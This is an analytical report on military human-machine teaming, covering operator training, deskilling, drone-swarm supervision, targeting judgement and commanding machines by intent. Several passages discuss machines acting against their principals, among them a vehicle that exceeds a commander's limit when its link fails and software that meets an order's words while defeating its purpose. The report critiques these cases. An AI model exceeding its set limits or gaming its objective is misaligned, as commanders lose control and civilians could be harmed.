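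In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 30 teams photographed targets with a simulated drone. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The pilot was someone working for the researchers in another room, but the other two believed it was a computer. For each photograph, the navigator passed on the route limits, the pilot and photographer agreed on height, speed and camera settings, and the photographer reported whether the picture had worked.

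The researchers trained the teams in three ways. Some flew a practice mission with a pilot that sent and requested information early, to teach them the habit. Others practised with a pilot that lowered their expectations of it and encouraged them to keep trying when it failed. The rest had ordinary training. In later missions, the researchers occasionally made the aircraft's equipment and the pilot fail.

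Teams that had practised with the early communicator shared more information without being asked, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. Teams that had learned about its shortcomings kept steadier trust in it but performed no better than those with ordinary training, so a force that measured only trust would have thought this training had worked. Only about ten teams received each kind of training, and a person playing a computer may behave differently from a real computer.

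Guidance during early practice also seems to help. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies in which people who received guidance on using an AI partner worked with it more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, but did not do the task better. In a later study, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues), guidance again made teamwork more robust, and scores also tended to rise. Telling three million people to log in and learn is closer to self-paced training than to guided training.

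Ryseff wants soldiers to learn through repeated practice how a machine behaves, much as they get to know a colleague. He therefore favours putting prototypes into exercises early, with safety rules such as minimum distances between soldiers and robotic vehicles. Otherwise, he warns, soldiers will have to learn under enemy fire. Like the handler model, this approach works best if the machine changes little between training and war.

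### Co-learning

In co-learning, the person and the machine learn from each other. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this process with six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared situational awareness, the person's trust, the AI's authority to act, and the person's mental workload. In the model, the person learns faster when the AI gives useful feedback and more slowly when overloaded.

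The AI's authority *U* changes at the rate

*k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*

where *T* is trust, *S* is shared awareness, *σ* is uncertainty in the environment, and the three *k* values are weights. Authority therefore grows as trust and awareness grow, and shrinks as uncertainty grows.

Maathuis and Cools ran the model on an invented mission in which a planner and an AI had one hour to judge whether a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city would cause excessive civilian harm. At the start, *T* was 0.40, *S* was 0.25 and *σ* was 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The AI therefore gained authority at a rate of 0.18. With these weights, even raising *σ* to 1 would leave the rate slightly above zero, so the AI loses authority only if trust or awareness also falls.

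That is roughly what happened. For the first half hour, both partners learned and the AI's authority rose cautiously. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight process could adjust, and the AI abruptly lost its authority. The run is a useful warning about sudden mid-task handovers, but no people took part, and the result depends on the numbers the researchers chose. They also cite an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which co-learning exercises improved people's understanding of their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

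Co-learning has another drawback for an armed force. If each machine adapts to its operator, test results from one copy may no longer apply to another, and an operator who moves to a different unit may have to start again.

### Training people to check

The best way to learn to catch errors is probably to practise on outputs that contain some. An instructor takes past outputs that analysts have confirmed and inserts into some the mistakes the tool tends to make, such as a wrong label or an outdated entry. The trainee reviews them at the pace of real work. The instructor then goes through every error the trainee missed and every correct output the trainee rejected, and runs the exercise again with new material.

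The error rate should vary between exercises. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people showed more automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A trainee who always finds ten errors in 100 outputs may also start looking for exactly ten.

Trainees also need practice without the tool. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 thesis by Michael Brode, which argues that battle managers must train with and without automation so that they know what it can do, when to override it and how to carry on if it fails. For example, an analyst could search one set of images by hand and a similar set with the software, then compare the results. In a later exercise, the instructor could switch the software off halfway through without warning.

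People also need to see their own record, and a simple override rate isn't enough. Suppose an analyst has reviewed 1,000 outputs from a tool that is right 95 percent of the time:

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepted | 930 | 30 |
| Analyst overrode | 20 | 20 |

An analyst reviewing an AI tool's output corrected 20 wrong answers but made 20 right answers wrong, so the review did not improve the tool's accuracy. The override rate hides this, because 40 overrides looks about right for a tool that made 50 mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests must measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. It adds that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make, however confidently the AI offers to make them.

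A force could turn these exercises into a certificate for a particular task, such as confirming vehicles in desert imagery, instead of one for "using AI". The test must include many errors for candidates to catch. If the pass mark is 80 percent of them, an analyst who typically catches only half has a 19 percent chance of passing a test with five errors, but less than a 1 percent chance with 20. At one error in every 200 outputs and 50 outputs a day, 20 real errors would take 80 working days to appear, so the examiners would have to plant them. Candidates who know they are being tested will also be more alert than in ordinary work, so their scores are probably an upper limit on how well they would do on the job.

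### Retraining after an update

An update can make an operator's experience misleading. If a new version of a detector is better in snow but more easily fooled by camouflage nets, an analyst trained on the old version will waste time checking snowy pictures and trust the detector too much on pictures with nets.

One remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same test images and pick out the images on which their answers differ. Operators then practise on these images and retake the part of their test that the update affects. The British rules already require project teams to involve users in testing a retrained AI, and those sessions could supply the practice material.

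The time operators spend renewing certificates depends on how often the models change. If renewal took four hours and all 100,000 Maven users had to do it after monthly updates, each update would take 400,000 hours in total, or 48 hours a year per user. A half-hour test limited to what had changed would take each user six hours a year. The four-hour renewal seems impractical given the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. A force could also update the models for targeting less often than those for office work, so that operators have time to learn each version.

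### Losing the skill to check

People who rarely do a task themselves may get worse at it, and therefore at judging whether a machine has done it well. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes how an aid can improve the joint performance of person and machine while weakening the person's ability to work alone.

Suppose software finds 90 of 100 missile launchers, and an analyst finds half of the ten it missed. Working alone, the analyst would find 80. If the analyst's skill falls by a fifth, the pair finds 94 launchers instead of 95, a loss that nobody is likely to notice. But if the software then stops working, the analyst finds 64 instead of 80.

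The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors then used the software on some days and not on others. Before it was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, on the days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4 percent.

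The doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have become less attentive when the software was off. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall, since the study compared only about three months before with three months after. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

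A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software. After it was removed, neither they nor the more experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. Three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had learned with AI later did better without it.

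Military analysts could lose more skill than these doctors did. A doctor with the software still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, whereas an analyst who only confirms or rejects the software's boxes may stop searching altogether. The Polish doctors also did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If they did lose skill despite this, an occasional day of manual practice may not be enough for analysts. But none of these studies measured how well people check an AI's output, and no comparable measurements exist for targeting staff. A headquarters could test its analysts without the software before it introduces a new tool and every few months afterwards.

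### Whether training shifts the blame

Some people would object that training lets a force blame operators for mistakes caused by a confusing display or an impossible workload. Investigators find that the operator had passed the course, and the more certificates the operator holds, the easier it is to call the mistake negligence.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show how a manufacturer can leave operators to deal with a fault in its design. The aircraft's automatic system for pushing the nose down relied on a single sensor, according to Air University's summary of a 2025 paper by Shannon Beers. Boeing left the system out of the flight manuals, which avoided the cost of simulator training. When the sensor gave false readings, the pilots faced automatic nose-down commands and contradictory warnings that nobody had trained them to handle. Training might have saved some of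 them, but Beers argues that designers shouldn't rely on perfect human performance in a crisis to make up for a preventable flaw.

An armed force can create the same problem through its orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if people trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies because they are following official procedures, the fault lies with senior leaders rather than a biased operator. Training can give operators knowledge, but not the time or authority that meaningful control also requires.

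Good training also reveals faults in design and tempo. Suppose 30 certified analysts catch 80 percent of planted errors when they have ten minutes for each target, but only 30 percent when they have one minute. The tempo is at fault, not the analysts, because the same people did well with more time. If most of them miss the same kind of error even at the slower pace, the display or the data is probably at fault. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* similarly treats time as both a constraint and something to plan for.

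The reply works only if the results bind the people who set the pace. A certificate could state how many targets per hour the analyst was handling when they passed, and a commander who ordered a faster pace would have to record the decision and answer for the errors that followed. Otherwise the objection is right, and the certificate mainly protects the institution that issued it.

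## From operating one machine to supervising many

Armed forces now want each operator to take charge of more machines, but even a well-trained operator can attend to only so much at once. Military uncrewed aircraft usually have at least one operator each, a baseline that *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating such operations, takes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without radio links or GPS.

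In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines that act by themselves, watches them, and steps in when needed. A pilot who steers one drone is busy all the time, holding its height, following the route and avoiding obstacles. When software does most of that work, the supervisor assigns jobs to the drones, looks for any that have gone wrong, settles conflicts when two need the same airspace, and takes over when the software can't handle a situation. This work comes in bursts, so the number of machines one person can handle depends on how often the bursts come and how long they last.

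### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. The usual formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long it then needs a person's help. If a drone can search alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the supervisor can help nine other drones while the first one searches. The fan-out, or the number of drones one person can supervise, is therefore ten.

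The formula leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the supervisor. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) distinguishes kinds of delay that include the time a drone queues while the supervisor helps another and the time the supervisor takes to notice and understand a new situation. Adding two minutes of waiting to each interaction gives 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1, so fan-out falls from ten to four. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including waiting time in a simulation cut predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because supervisors had lost track of the situation. Even when highly automated aircraft needed help only in exceptional cases, the prediction fell by 36 percent.

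The original formula works only if each machine requests help just as the supervisor finishes with the last one. In practice, requests sometimes coincide. The table shows what happens if the nine minutes and the one minute are only averages and the actual times vary at random.

| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention | Machines working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
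| 4 | 39% | 20 seconds | 3.5 |
| 7 | 64% | 1 minute | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes | 8.8 |

With ten machines, the average wait is about two minutes. Going from ten to 15 adds only about one working machine, because the others are queueing. The table shows that the estimate of four drones is too low if the drones are only queueing, since a supervisor with fewer drones has a shorter queue. The estimate is about right if the supervisor spends those two minutes working out what has happened, because no other drone gets help in the meantime.

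War makes the problem worse because one cause can affect every machine. If an enemy jams the navigation signals of ten drones at once, and each then needs one minute of the operator's help, the last one waits nine minutes. Measurements from quiet flights wouldn't reveal this delay.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that there is no universal limit on how many robots one person can supervise, because capacity depends on the task, the controls and how the robots behave. Earlier research put the limit at eight to 12 robots, according to Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. Supervisors can exceed that figure by commanding robots in groups. If a one-minute order sends out ten drones together, each takes only six seconds of the supervisor's time, and the formula gives a limit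 of 91 drones. But when the drones have different problems, the supervisor has to deal with them one at a time again.

### A swarm of about a hundred

DARPA tested group commands on a large scale in its OFFSET programme, which sent swarms of ground robots and small drones into mock towns on US military bases. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one team's "swarm commanders" during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two people took turns in the role. The one on duty sat in a building out of sight of the swarm, wore a virtual-reality headset, and gave orders such as "survey this building". Software could then choose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes.

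Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. A program used these data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (about 3 percent) showed overload.

Some periods were much harder than that average suggests. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to launch 91 vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. During the first 35 minutes, 70 of 432 estimates (16 percent) showed overload, compared with less than 5 percent in the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the team was struggling with a failing communications network.

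The estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers had to estimate visual workload with a model, and stress probably raised some of the other readings. The commanders generally rated their own workload lower. Both had helped to develop the system and had years of practice, so ordinary soldiers might have found the job harder.

The commanders' accounts suggest that automation failures strained them more than the number of vehicles did. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could no longer be trusted to choose vehicles. On one shift it mixed real drones with simulated ones, and the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. On another occasion, the commander described the team as "flying blind" because the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

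Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots, and the evidence supports them for this mission. But other people changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on orders, and told the commander what to do next. In the programme's other team, one user controlled 174 vehicles, but Taranta and colleagues divide the work into five roles. A commander planned the mission, an operator directed the swarm, an engineer monitored the vehicles and network, and a field officer and support staff launched and recovered the vehicles. Better batteries would remove some of this work. Until then, an army that counts only the person controlling the swarm will greatly underestimate how many people it needs.

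OFFSET also didn't test judgement about targets. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives, and a vehicle that read a tag could look up what it represented, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. Adams and colleagues expect that a system that had to recognise real objects, and sometimes got them wrong, might add to the commander's workload. Live video had been of little use in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and vehicles often lost contact, so the commander could not have checked many targets by eye.

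When robots rarely need a supervisor's attention, the supervisor has fewer chances to notice their mistakes. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered a DARPA contest in underground exploration and designed its robots to work with very little human involvement. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or the wrong locations. The team then found that quick human intervention helped in some situations. A longer neglect time raises fan-out, but this helps only if the machine is working acceptably and not failing to report a problem.

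### Fighter pilots and uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for the new type. By September 2026, one of the new jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had flown alongside crewed F-35s, but *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) presents those flights as a step towards real teaming.

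That step came in early October, when an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave the drone high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November, Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation and practised fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

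These tests show that a pilot can give such an aircraft a task without steering it, and that software can fly several together. They don't show how many a pilot could direct in combat. A pilot in a single-seat F-22 also has to fly the aircraft, watch for threats and use its weapons. If each drone needs one minute of attention in every ten, as in the earlier figures, a full-time supervisor could direct at most ten, but a pilot with a quarter of their time to spare could direct only two. The pilot will also have the least time to spare during combat, which is probably when the drones need the most direction. Large exercises with crewed aircraft, such as the one Trevithick (2026) describes in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, are a better place to measure this than a demonstration with one drone.

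### Drone operators in Ukraine

Ukraine wants more drones per operator because it is short of soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold its front line. Yet the small attack drones used in much of the fighting have typically needed several people each: a pilot, someone to navigate or watch the picture from a second drone, and someone to prepare the explosives.

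Some units are trying to have one person control several drones. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, puts one pilot in charge of five bomber drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a similar system for carrying supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

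Launching the drones one after another can prevent the queue that the fan-out formula ignores. Suppose each of five drones needs three minutes of manual control at the end. If they all arrive together, the fifth has to circle for 12 minutes, perhaps within range of enemy guns. Spacing their arrivals three minutes apart removes the wait. This spacing works well for delivering supplies, but attackers often want their drones to arrive together to overwhelm the defences.

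The ministry says that one battalion's deliveries doubled within a month of using the system. It doesn't say whether the battalion also had more drones or better weather, or how many people the work took before and after.

People generally still make the final decision to strike. In the most common form of AI assistance, the operator chooses a target on the video and locks on to it. Software then steers the drone for the last stretch, so that jamming can't stop the attack. But jamming can stop the operator from calling off the attack if a civilian appears. People still disagree about how much further Ukraine should take autonomy. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics.

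### Taking over when automation fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the central difficulty of supervisory control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the person who takes over gets the hardest problems, with little recent practice and little knowledge of what has just happened. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor whose drone suddenly needs help has no time to do this.

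A person who supervises more machines checks each one less often. A supervisor who checks ten drones in turn, for one minute each, returns to each drone after nine minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres. The supervisor then has to find out where it is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong, while the other nine go unwatched.

More automation can't easily remove the need for such takeovers. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues point out that automated planners find routes and assign tasks faster than people do, but can fail when something unforeseen happens. People can then use their knowledge and experience to help, but only if they know what is going on.

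A supervisor may also have to take over a colleague's drones. Hunt and colleagues asked 34 people to watch seven-second clips of simulated drones and report the colour of one that vanished. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate when the number rose by eight than when it stayed the same. Participants watched at most 24 drones and did not control them, but the result suggests handing drones over a few at a time where possible.

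Designers can also make takeovers less urgent. A drone that circles at a safe height or flies home when it meets a problem gives the supervisor time to catch up, and a short summary of its last order and what has changed since would make that faster. Neither helps much if the drone is under fire or about to hit something. A force can also keep a second supervisor in reserve. When both OFFSET commanders ran the swarm together, the one wearing sensors showed no overload and said the workload had fallen. The other felt busier because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

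### Whether one person can judge many attacks

For cargo drones, a wait usually leads to a delay or a lost load. A supervisor of armed drones may also have to judge whether each attack is lawful and whether anything has changed since the drone took off.

Suppose ten drones each find a target at the same time and can circle for 15 minutes before they must return. A supervisor who needs three minutes to check each target can check five, so the other five drones must leave without attacking or attack unchecked. With 100 drones, the checks would take five hours. To approve all 100 targets within 15 minutes, the supervisor would have to spend only nine seconds on each, less than half the 20 seconds that some soldiers reportedly spent on Lavender's targets. One person therefore can't exercise separate legal judgement over many simultaneous attacks, however good the display is.

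The law doesn't always require a separate decision for each weapon. An artillery commander who orders a barrage judges the target area, the type of shell and the likely harm, but doesn't consider every shell individually. A commander could treat a swarm the same way by deciding in advance what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The ICRC has recommended limits of this kind for autonomous weapons since 2021.

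Limits on area and duration reduce the chance that civilians will arrive after the commander has judged the situation. Suppose software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a military one, and two civilian vehicles pass through an empty stretch of desert each hour. In a 30-minute attack, the drones would encounter one civilian vehicle on average, causing one wrong strike in every 50 missions. In a six-hour attack, they would cause about one wrong strike in every four missions. A limit on number caps the damage if the software is much worse than its tests suggested, since 20 drones with one warhead each can't make more than 20 wrong strikes.

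The same limits would fail in a town. If 600 civilian vehicles passed each hour, even the 30-minute attack would encounter 300 of them and make about six wrong strikes. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also forbids commanders from bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were a single target.

Limits also depend on what the commander knows when setting them. A boundary drawn around the military compound in Minab would have included the school. No limit on number, area or duration enables a drone to recognise that a soldier has surrendered since it took off. Either someone has to be watching, or the weapon has to attack only objects, such as radars or missiles, in places where people are unlikely to be nearby.

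Setting limits in advance can still be better than approving targets in a hurry. A commander who spends an hour studying an empty stretch of sea and then sets tight limits has probably exercised more judgement than a supervisor who approves 100 targets at nine seconds each. But limits are better only where almost everything that matches the target description is a lawful target and will stay one until the attack ends. Elsewhere, a supervisor should have no more armed drones than they can check before the drones have to turn back, which was five in the example.

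## Commanding machines by intent, and who answers for them

When a commander can't approve each attack, the machines need orders that still make sense after the situation changes. Armed forces have long had the same problem with people, such as a platoon that loses radio contact. Most Western armies prepare for this through mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and lets them choose the method. Some researchers now want commanders to direct machines the same way, which makes it harder to say who answers for a death that nobody specifically ordered.

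### Mission command among people

Suppose a company commander orders a platoon to hold a bridge until noon so that supply trucks can cross the river. The platoon finds the bridge destroyed and a shallow crossing a kilometre downstream, and its radio has failed. Unless its lieutenant knows the purpose of the order, the platoon will guard the ruins instead of moving to the crossing.

The practice goes back some 150 years to the Prussian Army. NATO and the armies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all profess it, though Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing that Western forces apply it quite differently. They pick out six common principles, which Australian doctrine explains roughly as follows:

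- Mutual trust is the confidence that commanders and subordinates have in each other, based on competence at the task.
- Shared understanding means that everyone grasps the problem, and the commander has to make sure they do.
- Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state.
- Mission orders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave out how.
- Disciplined initiative is the duty to act without new orders when that serves the intent.
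- Risk acceptance means weighing the danger of acting against the danger of doing nothing, then deciding.

The principles depend on each other. The lieutenant will leave the bridge only if the commander has explained about the trucks and the lieutenant trusts the commander not to punish a sensible departure from the order.

### An evacuation by machine

Hepworth and colleagues call their approach to commanding machines by intent "meaningful human command". A person sets the purpose and the limits and remains accountable for the result, while the machine chooses the method. Unlike meaningful human control, this doesn't require someone to be able to step in at any moment.

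They illustrate the idea with a fictional mission. Enemy fire has left a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery, and air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander chooses an uncrewed ground vehicle, whose software offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, and the slowest is steep and well hidden. The commander picks the third, a partly covered track that falls between them in speed. The spoken order puts concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

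On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so the software slows it down to keep it hidden. This adds 2 to 3 percent, which the order allows. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7 percent, and the message to the commander doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The link returns partway along, the commander approves the change, and the casualty reaches the surgeons.

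Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, much like the lieutenant's move to the crossing. The stakes were low. On a one-hour journey, the limit allowed a delay of three minutes and the detour took just over four. But the vehicle still exceeded a limit because its software put the purpose of the mission first.

The same reasoning could be disastrous in a weapon. Suppose a commander tells a drone to destroy a rocket launcher and to ask before leaving a five-kilometre square. The launcher drives out of the square towards a village, and the link fails. Destroying the launcher serves the purpose, but the commander drew the boundary to protect the village. A lieutenant would probably understand that the boundary mattered more than the delay limit. With a machine, the commander has to specify in the order which limits it may exceed.

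In this story, the vehicle also gains freedom when it loses the link. If a weapon worked that way, an enemy could loosen its limits by jamming the link, perhaps to provoke an attack on civilians. For limits that protect people, it is safer to give a drone fewer permissions when it loses the link and can no longer ask for approval.

### Orders for foreseeable situations

The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier and more restrictive proposal, Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023). Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants commanders to sign an "advance control directive" before they send out a machine that will be out of contact, too fast to follow or too slow to hold anyone's attention. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive used in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for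 themselves.

The directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can work in, list the missions and actions the commander authorises, and record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has approved. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, until people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks.

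For the evacuation mission, a good directive would have included an instruction for a detour of more than 5 percent while the link was down. The commander would then have made that decision beforehand, with advice, and anyone could check it later. In Hepworth and colleagues' version, the software works out what to do from the intent. This copes better with surprises but leaves more doubt about what the commander agreed to.

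Planners can't write an instruction for every situation. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent, such as fog, jamming or civilians nearby, can combine in 1,024 ways, and 20 conditions can combine in more than a million. Discussing just the 1,024 combinations for ten minutes each would take a planning team about 171 hours. One instruction can cover many combinations, but the planners still have to think of the conditions. They also have to consider what the machine should do when it isn't fighting. Devitt asks, for example, whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat full of civilians should reveal its position to help them.

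Devitt reports ample evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and people can't foresee the choices they will face. Detailed military orders can fail too. At Goose Green, in the 1982 Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. But Devitt argues that designers can limit a machine to the few functions for which planning works, and that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind.

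This reply works better for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship than for a drone over a town. The two proposals also combine well, since a signed directive could set the limits that protect people and the commander's intent could guide the machine's choices within them.

### Whether command carries over from people to machines

Armies are already interested in this approach. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a research programme that set out to bring robots into the cycle of intent, trust and understanding, so that soldiers don't have to spend most of their attention operating them. In Australia, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving officers, from major to major general, for *From Tools to Teammates*, and suggest that mission command could lead to new ways of commanding people and machines together.

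The argument of Hepworth and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person has to supervise a machine directly, the machine loses much of the advantage of being autonomous.
2. The enemy will jam or attack the links that direct supervision depends on.
3. Commanders already delegate decisions to people they can't supervise, and remain accountable for the results.
4. Commanders should therefore delegate to machines in the same way.

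The first premise, like the argument from speed, is much weaker for a planned strike on a building. The second is hard to dispute after the war in Ukraine, but jamming is also a reason not to deploy a machine, or to give it only tasks that stay harmless if it loses contact with its operators. The third is true, but the conclusion follows only if whatever makes delegation to people acceptable also applies to machines.

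Hepworth and colleagues assess which of the six principles a machine can meet. They start from ratings that the security scholar Robert Bunker published in 2020 and raise four of them.

| Principle | Bunker's rating, 2020 | Revised rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | It depends | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | It depends | Yes |
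| Mission orders | It depends | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | It depends | Yes, within limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues based these ratings on judgement rather than experiments. They cite recent progress in AI, which has been real and fast, since language models can now turn a spoken order into a workable plan. But they also rely on the evacuation story, in which the vehicle follows its intent because they wrote it that way. The "yes" for shared understanding is the most doubtful, because they write later in the paper that researchers have neither measured nor even defined what a machine understands.

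Accepting risk also changes when a machine replaces a lieutenant. A lieutenant who accepts a 10 percent chance of detection on a route may die as a result, and the commander may have to live with that. Software can calculate the same chance and compare it with a limit, but it can't accept the risk, so the commander alone must do so.

#### One-way trust

Mutual trust is marked "no" in both columns. Bunker rules it out partly because machines have no morals or emotions and don't understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", according to a summary by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). Hepworth and colleagues accept this but think one-way confidence can be enough, provided the machine is reliable and people oversee it.

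It probably is for carrying a casualty. But trust between people also lets a lieutenant tell the commander that an order is unlawful or that the plan won't work. Designers can program a machine to refuse certain orders, but only for problems they foresee, and soldiers often recognise a bad order because of something nobody expected.

#### Obeying the words and missing the purpose

A machine can also satisfy an order while defeating its purpose. If designers reward it for the number of trucks that cross the river, it may send them across empty. If an order puts concealment first, a vehicle carrying a bleeding passenger can follow it very well by staying parked under thick trees. The commander in the story prevents this by setting a time limit, but every such fix depends on foreseeing the mistake.

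Hepworth and colleagues give a milder example, a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. A quirk in how the designers rewarded the software makes it favour familiar data when it picks which beacon to follow, but the soldiers would assume the vehicle had grown fond of the sergeant. People who misread the cause would mispredict what the vehicle does when the sergeant goes on leave.

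In the evacuation story, the vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main limits back to the commander before it sets off, as a soldier would. This lets the commander catch any words it misheard. It is weaker evidence that the software will carry out the order sensibly, since a language model can restate an order perfectly and still act on it badly. A better check would run the same order in a simulator with a fallen tree, a failed communications link and a wounded stranger on the road, and show the commander what the vehicle does.

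#### Nothing to punish

A lieutenant who commits a war crime can go to prison, and knowing this gives lieutenants a reason to obey the law when nobody is watching. Engineers can retrain a machine or switch it off, but no threat will deter it. A commander who delegates a task to a machine instead of a subordinate therefore removes one of the two people who may have to answer for a crime.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that accountability stays with people, through the controls that already govern a military unit. They also allow a machine to split up its task and delegate parts to other machines. The commander would then answer for orders that one machine wrote for another. If each machine in the chain rewords the intent slightly, the last one may act on an instruction the commander never gave.

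### Agents as subordinates

Nichols makes the bolder argument that senior leaders should stop treating AI agents as tools for individual people and organise them as forces under human commanders. The commanders would direct the agents by stating their intent. They would also have to take responsibility for every risk, because an agent, unlike a soldier, can't answer for what it does.

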